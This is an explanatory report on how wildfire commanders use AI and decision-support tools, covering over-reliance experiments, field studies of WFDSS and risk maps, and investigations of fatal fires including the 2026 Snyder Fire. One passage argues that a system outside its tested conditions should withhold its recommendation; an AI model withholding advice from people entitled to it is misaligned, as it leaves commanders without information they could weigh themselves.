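Sun divides researchers' remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using "cognitive forcing functions", such as a delay before the AI's advice appears. These reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But they also made people reject correct advice more often, and participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. During a wildfire, a forced delay also gives the fire more time to spread.

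In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people decide whether checking the AI is worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more.

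These experiments do not show how often explanations help in practice. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on rules or attributions often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did.

### Why the results conflict

The effort of checking the AI's answer accounts for many of the differences between the experiments' results. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that reading an AI's explanation of a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage, so some people accept the answer without checking it. In a hard maze, by contrast, checking a route is much easier than finding one.

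Even on a hard task, an explanation may not help people check the AI's answer. Highlighting words did little to help people spot fake hotel reviews, a very hard task, because knowing that a word counted towards "genuine" does not tell anyone whether the review is genuine. On a fire, a commander can check "crews will finish the line by 3:30" by radio, much as someone can check a route through a maze. An attribution of 350 acres of growth to wind is more like a highlighted word. It may be faithful to the model, but it gives her nothing to check unless it also states the wind speed.

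Time limits can also make people follow AI advice more or less closely, depending on when they see it. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments in which people with less time seem to have favoured whatever came first. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time stuck more closely to its wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after participants had chosen, and those with less time stuck more closely to their own choice.

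Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders and found that people under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, with similar accuracy. Showing the advice first may suit a routine choice with a reliable system, but it is riskier for an experienced commander who often spots the system's mistakes. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that none of these three experiments used experts in the task.

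Expertise does not have a consistent effect either. Chen's tutors followed less of the wrong advice than the crowdworkers did, but also rejected more of the right advice. Their training had not made them better at the task, since they scored 70% without AI and the crowdworkers 71%. Their average age was 22, so they are a poor comparison for a fire officer with decades of experience. Knowledge matters when it helps someone spot the AI's mistakes, as a commander's would if she knew that a bridge was out.

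Some disagreements between experiments remain hard to explain. Haduong and Smith copied much of their design from a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues and recruited similar crowdworkers. LIME explanations made people in the earlier experiment more willing to accept correct advice, but they made Haduong and Smith's participants less willing when there was no extra pressure. If the effect can reverse between two such similar experiments, nobody can predict how large it would be at a wildfire.

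### What short tasks miss about commanders

Crowdworkers can only accept or reject an answer using what is on the screen, while a commander can also call the lookout, ask a crew boss how the line is going, or hold the ridge for now and order everyone out if gusts pass 25 mph. An explanation might be most useful for helping her decide whom to call, but none of these experiments measured that.

A time limit of ten to thirty seconds is realistic for the fastest wildfire decisions, but most decisions allow longer. Interruptions and fatigue may then matter more than reading speed.

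The AI in these experiments was also wrong often, up to half the time, and many participants knew to expect mistakes. A commander might use a system all July without seeing a mistake, and by August she could be far less watchful than a crowdworker who has just seen the AI fail in a practice question. A half-hour experiment cannot show how her checking would change over a season.

Participants in the hotel experiment could reject a review's label without affecting anyone else, and the largest penalty they faced was 80 cents. A commander who rejects a recommendation may have to stop crews who are already moving, and her decision puts their lives at risk.

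### When reading pays for itself

Whether a commander should read an explanation depends on how many acres it saves and how many burn while she reads. Suppose the system's advice is wrong 20% of the time and each wrong decision loses 100 acres. If she reads the explanation, she catches half of the errors but also rejects 5% of the good advice, again losing 100 acres each time. The fire burns 2 more acres for every minute she spends reading.

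Over 100 decisions, the advice is wrong 20 times. By reading the explanations, the commander catches 10 of those errors and saves 1,000 acres. She also rejects 4 of the 80 good recommendations, which loses 400 acres. The net saving is 600 acres, or 6 acres per decision. If each minute of delay loses 2 acres, reading saves land overall only if it takes less than three minutes per decision.

In general, if $p$ is the share of advice that is wrong, $c$ the share of errors that reading catches, $r$ the share of good advice it makes her reject, $L$ the cost of a mistake and $d$ the cost of a minute's delay, the break-even time is:

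$$t = \frac{L\,[\,pc - (1-p)\,r\,]}{d}$$

Small changes to the invented numbers make a large difference:

| Change from the original example | Acres saved per decision, before delay | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 minutes |
| Advice is wrong 10% of the time | 0.5 | 15 seconds |
| Reading catches a quarter of the errors | 1 | 30 seconds |
| Delay costs 10 acres a minute | 6 | 36 seconds |
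| Advice is wrong 40% of the time | 17 | 8.5 minutes |

The calculation assumes that reading helps people catch errors, but written reasons did not help Chen's tutors do this. If the tutors' figures replaced the invented ones, reading would save 2.2 acres per decision and be worth the delay if it took less than 66 seconds. The whole gain would come from accepting more good advice, because the tutors also accepted more of the wrong advice when they read a reason for it. An agency that measured only the average saving could mistake this greater acceptance of advice for better judgment.

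Acres are also a poor measure when a mistake could trap a crew. If holding the ridge is much more dangerous than falling back, wrongly accepting advice to hold does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it, so a longer check may be worthwhile. Delay might also do less harm if the crews can keep cutting the line, or get their trucks ready to leave, while the commander reads.

A commander does not have to read every explanation in full. If the system is usually right in moderate wind but wrong 40% of the time in stronger gusts, reading the explanations helps her much more on windy afternoons. A line giving the range of conditions the system was tested in takes only a few seconds to read and can help her decide which recommendations to spend more time on.

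## How fire managers use the decision tools they already have

Fire managers already have to choose which computer results are worth their time. Researchers have asked about 200 people who work on American wildfires how they use their current maps, forecasts and planning software. They often used a tool to check or document a decision they had already made, and trusted it more when they knew the person running it.

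### What the federal system asks people to do

*Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression* (Fillmore, 2023) describes how federal managers document wildfire decisions in WFDSS. They must mark the area that the decision covers, list what the fire could damage, set objectives, choose a course of action, explain the choice and estimate the final cost. The program provides maps, spread forecasts and a risk rating. It also recommends what level of management team the fire needs, but managers choose the strategy.

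A predecessor from around 1980, the Escaped Fire Situation Analysis, did rank strategies. It put first the option with the lowest expected total of firefighting costs and net damage. Researchers in the 1980s found that its results varied widely with the judgment of the person filling it in. If a program like that ranked the ridge first because it would cost $2 million less than the road, the explanation could be faithful even though the $2 million came from the user's guess.

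Fillmore took a random sample, spread across types of user, from 368 Forest Service employees in the Southwest with WFDSS accounts. In 2020 he interviewed 46 of them, including administrators, dispatchers, firefighters and biologists. These 46 were about 42% of the eligible people he tried to contact, and people who disliked WFDSS may have been less likely to reply.

The interviewees said that a small group usually met within a day of a fire starting, typically the agency administrator, the incident commander, fire staff and specialists such as biologists. One administrator thought a group taking more than two hours was doing something wrong, and some preferred to publish a rough decision and refine it later. The interviewees found the program most useful on slow fires that they were allowing to burn for the good of the forest. One person who had commanded such fires said, "I've never dealt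 with it for suppression." The commander on the ridge has ten minutes, so her crews would be at work long before a group could publish a decision.

Few people could run the program well. Interviewees called these people "drivers" and often mentioned them by name. One said their forest had perhaps two and needed more.

### Overriding a recommendation

WFDSS's advice on what level of team should run a fire is the closest thing in these studies to a suppression recommendation, and many managers did not feel bound by it. Experienced managers spoke openly about "gaming" the program to match their own view of the fire. One administrator told Fillmore, "I'm a selector of information and we make our own decisions."

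Others were more cautious because they feared that if they overrode the program and the fire went badly, someone could trace the result back to that choice. People who often helped assess risk wanted more written explanation of how a group had reached its ratings, especially when the ratings differed from the program's results.

Fear of blame could lead commanders to rely too much on an AI system. If a decision turns out badly, a commander who followed the system's advice can cite that advice in her defense, but one who rejected it has to defend her own judgment.

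Gaming can hide a manager's disagreement with the program's recommendation. Suppose the program recommends a national team, and a manager lowers one risk rating until the program recommends the local team. The published decision would match the recommendation, and an agency that counted how often its staff followed recommendations would count this as acceptance.

### Deciding, confirming and writing it up

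*Wildfire decision support tools* (Rapp, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 papers, nearly all American, on how managers had used existing wildfire tools. It distinguishes uses that help people decide, such as finding options and comparing their consequences, from uses such as confirming what someone already thinks or documenting a decision.

Decision tools have helped managers in some cases. In one, managers found backup control lines by using boundaries that local staff had drawn before the fire. Crews scouted these lines and improved many of them, and some of the lines held the fire.

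In another study, managers said that a set of risk maps had confirmed their plans or helped them see whether someone needed to inspect the ground, but had not changed their actions. Noble and Paveglio (2020), also in the review, found that managers mostly used WFDSS to justify and document decisions afterwards. WFDSS results came too late, so the managers had relied on experience and intuition.

Checking a plan already chosen can still be useful if a bad result could change it. If a commander has chosen a ridge and a map rates it poorly, she can call a lookout before committing her crews. But she learns nothing if she only looks for maps that support her choice. Rapp and colleagues warn that confirming expertise can turn into confirmation bias.

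Commanders could use the same explanation to make a decision or to justify it later, so an agency would need to know when people read it. For example, "Crews will finish 40 minutes before the fire arrives" can help a commander choose the ridge at 2:40 and justify that choice at midnight.

### What made people believe a map

The Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance dashboard is a free website with several kinds of map. One shows potential control locations. Others show where suppression would be difficult, where dead trees could fall on crews, and how long it would take to get an injured firefighter to a hospital by ground.

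Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*, collected 94 usable survey responses, 36 of them incomplete, covering 69 fires in 2021. They also interviewed 14 people who had worked on two fires in 2022, one in New Mexico and one in Oregon. Most survey respondents said the maps were accurate, easy to interpret and relevant to their decisions. Just over half had used them to frame a WFDSS decision.

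These results probably overstate the dashboard's popularity. Its leaders helped design the survey and recruit respondents, and the researchers could not calculate a response rate. The researchers think their sample leaned towards early adopters.

People trusted the maps more after seeing that a fire's final edge matched them. That match is weak evidence for the maps if crews used them to decide where to fight the fire. A stronger test would also look at fire lines that crews built where the map gave a low score.

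One administrator complained that when the maps favoured a large containment area around a fire, people tended to disregard them, rely on local knowledge, and build another line that the fire burned over or never reached. But a member of a management team remembered crews succeeding where the maps indicated they could not, probably because the weather or season had changed.

Both could be right, because the main maps use fixed conditions instead of the day's weather. An explanation that gave the weather used to calculate a score would help people tell these cases apart. A manager would have reason to try a line the map rated poorly on a cool, damp day, but on a hot, windy day she would need a better reason than having held a similar line in May.

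Extreme fires affected managers' trust in decision tools in different ways. Some looked for new tools because fires no longer behaved like those they knew. Others doubted that the models could handle such conditions or, under stress, went back to familiar methods and people. Stating the range of conditions a model was tested on would help here too, since both groups could see whether anyone had checked it on fires like the one they faced.

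For the 2025 season, the WFDSS program office released a version that can include the control location map. This makes the map easier to consult, but also easier to add to the record of a decision already made. At Mill Road, the commander's account left out the forecast that determined the system's advice. In WFDSS the opposite could happen, if a manager records the map as the reason for a choice it never influenced. Investigators might then blame the map for a bad decision or credit it with a good one.

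### The person who brings the forecast

For *Wildfire decision support tools*, Rapp (2020) interviewed 27 wildfire managers and fire weather professionals across the United States. Weather and fire behaviour models helped management teams communicate and plan, but did not determine their decisions. The models' results were sometimes unreliable, and managers did not always use them. Technical specialists used their expertise and their relationships with the rest of the team to try to overcome both problems. According to a later review by Rapp and colleagues, administrators and team members in the 2020 study valued and trusted the models more when they knew or trusted the specialist who ran them.

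A good analyst can do things that a fixed explanation on a screen cannot. The commander can ask about an option that the display leaves out, and the analyst can warn her that the forecast is six hours old or that the model does badly in narrow canyons. The analyst might also correct a bad input before she sees the result.

But people may also trust a forecast simply because they like the person presenting it, so a friendly analyst could be as persuasive with a poor model as with a good one. These interviews cannot separate the effects of a clearer explanation, a better forecast and familiarity with the analyst, because nobody gave managers the same forecast with and without the analyst.

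The evidence for training is weaker. People who had seen the dashboard before a fire were more comfortable using it, and many wanted formal courses, coaching or practice. These studies did not test whether trained managers were better at spotting a wrong result.

Local knowledge can show that a specific input is wrong. On one fire, evacuation estimates did not account for conditions that limited access to certain roads. Someone who knew the roads could correct that without understanding how the software worked.

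Crews can help managers judge a plan's risks and chance of success. Buettner, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation to support wildfire risk-based decision-making*, observed managers on three fires or groups of fires in 2023 and interviewed 30 people. The managers were using the Incident Strategic Alignment Process, a structured discussion of what needs protecting, the strategy, the risk to responders and the chance of success. On Colorado's Mosca Fire, they were considering whether to send in a hotshot crew. The crew's leaders explained their tactics, how they would reduce the danger and why they thought they could put the fire out. After some debate, the managers sent the crew, and the fire stopped at 8 acres, though one success does not prove that the risk was worth taking.

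Some hotshots disliked the process. One called it "a slap in the face" to train people for years and then not trust what they had to say. He also thought managers who were not with the crews missed opportunities that arose from moment to moment. An AI recommendation could cause the same resentment, especially if a crew could not challenge it.

### Getting the reasons to the crews

Crews also need to know the reasons for the decisions they carry out. Buettner and colleagues observed that frontline firefighters did not know about the alignment process and that managers' reasons did not reach them.

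Suppose managers give a control line a 10% chance of holding, but the crew learns this only after building it. The estimate would have been a reason to ask whether to build the line at all, but the crew has already done the work and taken whatever risks came with it.

A fireline with a 10% chance of holding can still be worth building. If holding would save nine houses, the line saves 0.9 of a house on average. That might justify a few hours' bulldozer work on safe ground, but hardly justifies putting twenty people with only one escape route above a fire. In the alignment process, a low chance of success is normally a reason to reconsider the strategy unless the risks are low and the payoff is high.

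After a crew has built the line, the estimate can still help them decide whether to stay on it, prepare another one behind it or leave early. They need to hear the estimate by radio or in a briefing, because an explanation that appears only on the commander's screen won't help them. They also need to know what conditions the estimate assumes, since one that assumes gusts of 40 mph means little if the forecast is for 15.

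### What the interviews leave open

These studies rely mainly on people's accounts of their own decisions. A manager may remember a map as decisive when she made up her mind before seeing it, or forget that it gave her the idea. Rapp and colleagues also point out that people can become more confident without making better decisions.

None of the 27 papers in the review directly tested whether a tool improved decisions. The reviewers would judge this mainly by whether people choose actions that fit their stated priorities, because a sensible plan can still fail if the wind changes. For example, if an administrator puts houses first, researchers could check whether a tool makes her more likely to choose the plan that best protects them. This would be fairer than counting burned acres, but an agency would still want to know whether crews were safer and fire lines held more often. The studies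 rarely connect tool use to such results.

The research also cannot measure over-reliance. Most of the tools provide information without recommending an action, so a manager who ignores a map of dead trees has not necessarily rejected any advice. The researchers did not record which results were right, so even clear distrust of a tool could be a mistake or good judgment.

Many of the researchers worked closely with the agencies whose tools they studied. The program office that manages WFDSS helped fund Fillmore's study, and he works for the Forest Service. Yet he concluded that managers were not using the system for the guidance its designers intended. That finding is more credible because his funders would not have wanted to hear it.

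Rapp and colleagues suggest a practical way to get better evidence. People training for senior posts on incident management teams take a course in which five to eight teams often work through identical simulated fires at the same time. An agency could give every team the same AI recommendation but show an explanation to only half of them. It could base the recommendation on a wrong wind forecast and count how many teams in each group noticed the error. Even with eight teams, each group would have only four, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, so the agency would have to repeat the experiment over many courses.

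### With an expert or without one

Most fire managers who answered the survey by Beeton and colleagues recommended dedicated funding for qualified analysts to help with their tools. One incident commander said that without an expert in the dashboard, "the dots are probably not going to get connected." These comments were about the dashboard, but the same reasoning supports having a qualified person check an AI recommendation before anyone acts on it.

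Thomas Grübler of OroraTech, by contrast, wants tools that non-experts can use too. He has a commercial interest in this, but the shortage of experts is real. If a forest has only two people who can run WFDSS well, it probably can't have an expert check every recommendation on every small fire. If a rule required that check, people could easily end up signing off on recommendations they had barely looked at.

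An explanation for an expert can be long and technical, and should include the inputs, the age of each forecast, the range of conditions in which the model was tested, and a way to rerun it with different winds, such as gusts of 28 mph. The commander then needs only the expert's conclusion and main doubt, such as "I wouldn't trust this above 25 mph." If a decision must be made in ten minutes, there may not be time even for that, so the expert and commander could agree at the morning briefing on the conditions under which they would disregard the system.

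When no analyst is available, the explanation has to include more of what an analyst would provide. It should include facts the user can check, such as the wind speed or whether a road is open, along with when to reject the recommendation and whom to call. When conditions are outside the range in which the system was tested, it may be safer for the system to withhold its recommendation than to add a warning, because a newcomer may not understand how much the warning matters.

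"Non-expert" can describe both a commander with twenty years on fires who knows nothing about machine learning and a newcomer who is good with software but can't tell whether crews can hold a ridge. The commander mostly needs to know what the model has left out, which a short explanation can often cover. The newcomer needs the commander's knowledge of fire, which Klein's team could not reduce to simple rules.

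## Who answered for failed suppression decisions in past fires

Some managers who used WFDSS were afraid to override it because someone might trace a bad fire back to that choice. Past fires give them some reason to worry, but the consequences have varied widely. Federal prosecutors charged the incident commander with manslaughter after four firefighters died in the Thirtymile Fire of 2001, but nobody faced charges after nineteen died in the Yarnell Hill Fire of 2013.

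Several separate processes can follow a death on a fire, and each needs different facts:

| Process | Question it has to settle | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning inquiry | How did this happen, and how can crews avoid it next time? | New training, equipment or procedures |
| Discipline | Did an employee break the agency's rules? | Reprimand, demotion or dismissal |
| Workplace safety enforcement | Did the employer expose workers to a danger it should have controlled? | Citations and sometimes fines |
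| Prosecution | Did someone commit a crime? | Probation or prison |
| Civil liability | Does anyone owe compensation? | Payment to families or landowners |
| Political accountability | Did senior officials set a defensible policy? | Hearings, new laws or loss of office |

### Thirtymile and the charges against its commander

On 10 July 2001, a crew of 21 went to finish putting out a small fire in the Chewuch River canyon near Winthrop, Washington. An abandoned campfire had started it. The fire grew, and by mid-afternoon the crew had pulled back. Some of them later drove up the canyon's only road to help engine crews with new spot fires, which embers start ahead of the main fire.

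The main fire then crossed the road behind 14 firefighters, including the incident commander, Ellreese Daniels. The road was a dead end, so they could not drive out. They went further up the canyon and waited for the fire. Some stayed on or near the road and others went up a rocky slope beside it. Tom Craven, Karen FitzPatrick, Jessica Johnson and Devin Weaver died in their shelters on the rocks.

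Forest Service investigators concluded that the leaders on the Thirtymile Fire had broken or disregarded all ten of the Standard Firefighting Orders, the basic safety rules for wildland crews. A separate board reviewed how the agency had managed the fire. Most of the board's members, including the chairman, came from the Forest Service, according to the list in the U.S. Forest Service's *Management Evaluation Report Thirtymile Fire* (2001). The agency also disciplined employees but did not publish their names.

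In July 2002, Congress passed Public Law 107-203, which requires the Agriculture Department's inspector general to investigate whenever a Forest Service employee dies because a wildfire traps or burns over them. The inspector general may not rely on the Forest Service's own investigation. The law made inquiries more independent. It also made them more likely to lead to prosecution, because the inspector general's staff include criminal investigators.

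In December 2006, more than five years after the fire, prosecutors charged Daniels with four counts of involuntary manslaughter and seven of making false statements. An agent of the inspector general had set out the evidence against him. To convict him of manslaughter, the prosecutors would have had to prove that he was grossly negligent, which is much worse than making a mistake, and that he knew or could have foreseen that his conduct threatened lives.

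In 2008 Daniels pleaded guilty to two misdemeanour counts of making false statements, and the prosecutors dropped the other charges, so no court decided whether his decisions on the fire were criminal. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and 90 days of work release, which lets a prisoner leave custody for a job.

Investigators needed to know when the leaders realised that the fire could cut off the road, which places they had considered as refuges, and why a helicopter had not dropped water until hours after crews first wanted it. Dispatch logs could help explain the helicopter's delay, but nobody had recorded what Daniels told the people on the rocks. He said he had ordered them down to the road. Survivors disputed this, and four of the people who could have settled the matter had died.

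### Two investigations of Yarnell Hill

On 30 June 2013 the Granite Mountain Hotshots were relatively safe on burned ground above the town of Yarnell, Arizona. They left that ground and walked down through unburned brush, apparently heading for a ranch that could have served as a refuge. Winds from a thunderstorm turned the fire towards them, and the fire cut them off.

The Arizona State Forestry Division, which was in charge of the Yarnell Hill Fire, commissioned the first investigation. Florida's state forester, Jim Karels, led it, according to TheBigRedGuide's *Yarnell Hill Fire Report Released*. In the *Yarnell Hill Fire Serious Accident Investigation Report* (2013), his team judged the managers' decisions reasonable and found no negligence or breach of policy. The investigators chose not to list errors and violations as causes. They wanted readers to consider how the situation had looked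 to the people in it, since a list of mistakes compiled in hindsight would teach other crews little.

Arizona's workplace safety regulator had to decide whether an employer had broken the law. It hired a consultancy, Wildland Fire Associates, which produced the *Granite Mountain IHC Entrapment and Burnover Investigation*. In December 2013 the regulator concluded that the forestry division had put protecting buildings and pasture ahead of firefighters' safety, even though crews could not have defended those buildings. It also faulted the division for keeping crews at work after managers knew their methods were failing and the wind would change. The state's industrial commission approved fines of $559,000.

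The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Karels's team mostly asked whether people had acted sensibly given what they knew, while the regulator asked whether the organisation should have put them in that position at all. But both teams also judged the managers' choices, and it is hard to reconcile calling those choices "reasonable" with finding that the managers valued pasture above lives.

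Neither team could establish why the hotshots left the burned ground. Investigators had almost no information about what the crew was doing or thinking during more than half an hour before it radioed that the fire had trapped it. Only the crew's lookout survived, and he had been elsewhere. The regulator could still reach its conclusion, because that depended on what managers knew about the wind, the buildings and the state of the fire. However, the U.S. Forest Service would not let the regulator interview the agency's employees, including members of a hotshot crew that had worked nearby.

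In 2015 a settlement ended both the lawsuit that 12 of the families had brought and the state's challenge to the citations. Each of those families received $50,000 and each of the other seven families received $10,000, a total of about $670,000. The forestry division admitted no wrongdoing. The amount is a poor measure of what the families wanted, because they had also sought changes in how agencies fight fires. The settlement also meant that no jury would decide whether the managers had been negligent.

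### What people knew during the Snyder Fire

Three federal firefighters died on the Colorado–Utah border on 27 June 2026, and a fourth, Nathan Matthews, died of his injuries on 24 July. All four had been working on the Knowles and Gore fires, which each covered about a tenth of an acre, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Grieving family wants to know why AZ crew wasn't pulled from wildfire*. The much larger Snyder Fire overran the firefighters from the west. They belonged to the Rifle Helitack crew, which travels by helicopter and has staff from both the Forest Service and the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, according to Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Knowles Fire Entrapment 2026* (2026). The National Interagency Fire Center's (NIFC) interagency standards require agencies to cooperate on an investigation when an accident involves more than one of them.

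The U.S. Wildland Fire Service and U.S. Forest Service therefore investigated together. Their *Serious Accident Investigation Team (SAIT) Update #1* (2026) describes a team made up entirely of wildland fire experts and is addressed to a senior official at each agency. The team was not independent of the organisations whose decisions it was examining.

Its final report came out on 12 November. The investigators interviewed dozens of people, including the survivor, according to KJZZ's *Should we have stopped?* (2026). From that account and Associated Press' *Investigation says understaffing and unexpected fire behavior led to firefighter deaths*, it is possible to set out who knew what on 27 June:

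| Time | What some people knew | What others did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Forecasters expected extreme fire weather | Dispatchers felt too overloaded to broadcast the required 10 a.m. forecast |
| Shortly before noon | A large fire was burning about eight miles west of the crew | Commanders on the Snyder and Jones fires lacked clear information about where the crew was |
| 2:30 p.m. | The aircraft supervising the nearby fires had left to refuel, and crosswinds kept its relief on the ground | The crew and their helicopter pilot thought an aircraft was still watching and would warn them |
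| After 2:30 p.m. | The pilot was radioing updates on the crew's location | The updates were reaching an aircraft on another fire, 30 miles away |

Most of the information that could have saved the crew existed, but nobody had the job of comparing crews' positions with the fires' paths, so the managers did not realise that five people were directly in front of the Snyder Fire. The crew could see some of the danger. Their squad leader, Emily Barker, texted her superintendent, "It looks like a sunset but it's 2:30 in the afternoon." At 2:56 he told her that a helicopter was coming for all five. According to Wildfire Today's *'Unfathomably' fast wildfire killed 4 wildland firefighters near Colorado-Utah border*, the crew had nine seconds between learning that the helicopter could not land and needing their shelters.

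The investigators could reconstruct much of this from records made at the time, including dispatch logs, satellite images, messages, a photograph that Barker took at 2:27 and a Snapchat video that another crew member, Nick Hutcherson, took from the helicopter. Under NIFC's *Interagency SAI Guide*, the federal handbook for serious accident investigations, the local office starts collecting documents before investigators arrive.

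Records of who knew what do not explain why people made their choices. The investigators traced the crew's presence to a policy of attacking new fires aggressively while they were small, and to a wish to protect sage-grouse habitat and a community downwind and to stop an invasive grass from spreading. They wrote that this policy "drove the decision" to send the crew in despite the forecast. The families can learn from this what influenced the decision, but not who weighed a tenth of an acre of burning wilderness against that forecast, or what would have made that person call the crew back.

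Dave Calkin, a former federal fire scientist, praised the report's description of events but told KJZZ that it did not address when the agencies should have stopped, and that he thought they should not have started that day. Hutcherson's parents asked who had been responsible for bringing the crew home while there was still time. The Wildland Fire Service replied that the investigation was meant to establish facts and identify lessons. That is a fair description of a learning inquiry, but some other process would have to determine who was responsible.

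The final report has 19 findings and no recommendations. The agencies first posted a version with causes and recommendations, then replaced it, saying they had published a working version by mistake. Wyoming Public Radio (2026) reported that the recommendations included more training for dispatchers, better communications and a single aerial supervisor when several fires burn in one area. The agencies did not tell its reporter why they removed the recommendations. Federal investigators have often put their factual findings in one document and their evaluation of management in another, as they did after Thirtymile, so the removal may have been routine. If so, the public still needs to see the second document to know whether anything will change.

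The Associated Press's account of the findings mentions no AI system. If there had been one, investigators would have needed to know what it recommended at 9:36 that morning, when the helicopter dropped the crew off, and whether it was using the day's forecast.

The 2002 law may also apply here, because the Associated Press reported that the firefighters worked for the two agencies. If any of the four who died was a Forest Service employee, the Agriculture Department's inspector general must investigate separately. The law does not cover employees of the Interior Department, which runs the Wildland Fire Service, so it could require an independent investigation of one death but not of another on the same crew.

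### Political responsibility for an aggressive policy

In April 2026, the agriculture and interior secretaries sent letters telling their agencies to use a "full suppression" strategy. The Daily World's *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk* (2026) quotes both letters. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, wanted "prompt, decisive" suppression, balanced with firefighter safety and a clear assessment of the chance of success.

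The officials who wrote that instruction can fault a commander under either half of it. If she holds back and the fire reaches a town, they can say she was not decisive. If she attacks and people die, they can say she misjudged the chance of success.

Critics blame the policy itself. Timothy Ingalsbee, a former firefighter who runs an advocacy group, attributed the Colorado deaths to it months before the investigators reported. The state foresters of Oregon and Washington were less convinced. Oregon's forester argued that the land was too dry that summer to let any fire burn. Washington's forester had not heard of federal crews taking extra risks, but he warned that setting goals without a strong message about safety could lead to such risks.

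The investigators linked the policy directly to the decision to send in the crew, which supports Ingalsbee's argument about Colorado. Their finding does not show that the policy made firefighting more dangerous everywhere.

Senior officials had taken positions before the evidence was available. Colorado Politics' *Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* reported that Brian Fennessy, the chief of the Wildland Fire Service, told a news conference he was "100% sure" the crew's presence was based on good decision making. On 30 July, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado called on the Senate floor for answers about the decisions that preceded the deaths. The investigators' preliminary update appeared hours later, according to KUNC's *Hickenlooper calls for investigation into firefighters killed in burnover* (2026), though the timing alone does not show that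 his speech prompted it.

After the final report, Michael Boren, the under secretary who oversees the Forest Service, told a conference that some decisions would be wrong and lead to deaths, and that the agencies would have to recover from them. He acknowledged the risk in advance but did not account for any particular decision.

### Why courts rarely judge suppression choices

Anyone who wants a court to examine a federal suppression decision faces several legal barriers. Families of federal employees who die on duty receive federal compensation and in return generally cannot sue the government for negligence. They usually cannot sue the commander either, because the government replaces the employee as the defendant in suits over negligence on the job.

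The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets landowners bring many negligence claims against the United States. But its discretionary function exception protects decisions that involve official judgment, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so the government can win even if the judgment was bad.

To decide whether the exception applies, courts first ask whether a law, regulation or policy specified exactly what the official had to do. If it did, the official had no discretion and the exception does not apply. If it left room for judgment, courts then ask whether that kind of judgment could involve weighing social, economic or political considerations.

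In *Miller v. United States* (1998), Oregon landowners claimed that the Forest Service had been negligent in fighting a fire that burned their property. Lightning had started several fires at once, and a federal appeals court found that the agency's plans and manuals left officials free to decide how to divide crews and equipment among them. Those decisions meant balancing cost, public safety, firefighters' safety and damage to natural resources, so the discretionary function exception applied and the landowners lost.

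The exception has limits. In *Green v. United States* (2011), the same court let landowners continue a claim that the Forest Service had failed to warn them about a fire its crews had lit to stop another. The government had not shown that deciding whether to warn them involved any question of policy.

There is a good argument for the exception. Suppose the commander pulls her crews off the ridge and nine houses burn. If the owners could sue whenever an expert witness thought the crews would have stopped the fire there, she and her agency would have a financial reason to leave crews on the ridge too long. A judge would also second-guess a choice between houses and lives that elected governments and their officials are supposed to make.

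The drawback is that a court can dismiss the case without learning why she fell back. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the second step depends on whether the choice could have involved policy, not on what the official was thinking. The government's defence would be the same whether she carefully weighed the houses against the crews or never thought about either. After a dismissal, her reasons would become known only through some other process, if at all.

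### Whether fear of prosecution silences witnesses

The charges against Daniels alarmed many firefighters. In 2007 the International Association of Wildland Fire surveyed people in its field, and some respondents said they would be less willing to take command roles. Others worried that anything they told a safety investigator might later appear in a criminal case.

A commander who talks to investigators for three hours soon after watching colleagues die may misremember something that a prosecutor later calls a lie. Refusing the interview avoids that risk, so a lawyer would probably advise silence. But the commander may be the only person who knows why the crew was there, and his silence could leave the next crew without a warning.

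Supporters of prosecution can answer that Daniels was convicted of making false statements, not of bad judgment. If witnesses could lie without consequence, investigators would draw the wrong lessons and the dead might be blamed. Supporters can also point out that agencies investigating themselves have reasons not to be fully candid, which was why Congress wanted an independent inquiry.

A promise of no blame also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns. Riva Duncan, who leads Grassroots Wildland Firefighters, said nothing in the Snyder findings was "earth-shatteringly new". KJZZ compared them with the findings from Idaho's Cramer Fire of 2003. Investigators there had also found that crews relied on a helicopter as their main way out and that aircraft were too busy to act as full-time lookouts, so the agencies had known about both problems for 23 years.

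The Snyder interviews are some evidence that people still speak openly. A trainee told investigators that the dispatch floor had "felt like chaos" from 8:30 in the morning, and an air tanker pilot described having to jettison a load as the scariest experience of their life. But admitting to having too much work is easier than admitting to having ordered five people onto a plateau and forgotten them, so the interviews are only weak evidence that people would admit to a mistake like that.

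The survey has a similar weakness, because it recorded only what people expected to do. To measure the effect on candour, researchers would need to compare witnesses' statements to investigators with radio logs and other records, both before and after the Daniels charges. Without that comparison, prosecution plausibly makes witnesses less candid, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Military aviation handles this problem with two inquiries. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline, claims and the public. Wildland firefighting could adopt something similar. Families would then never learn some of what the safety team found, which would be hard for parents who are already asking why their son was still at the fire.

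Better records would help whichever side is right. If an order and the reason for it are logged at the time, investigators depend less on the commander's willingness to talk, and an honest commander has some protection against a faulty memory.

### An inquiry into a computer's warning

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew acted on that classification with about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence investigated the incident.

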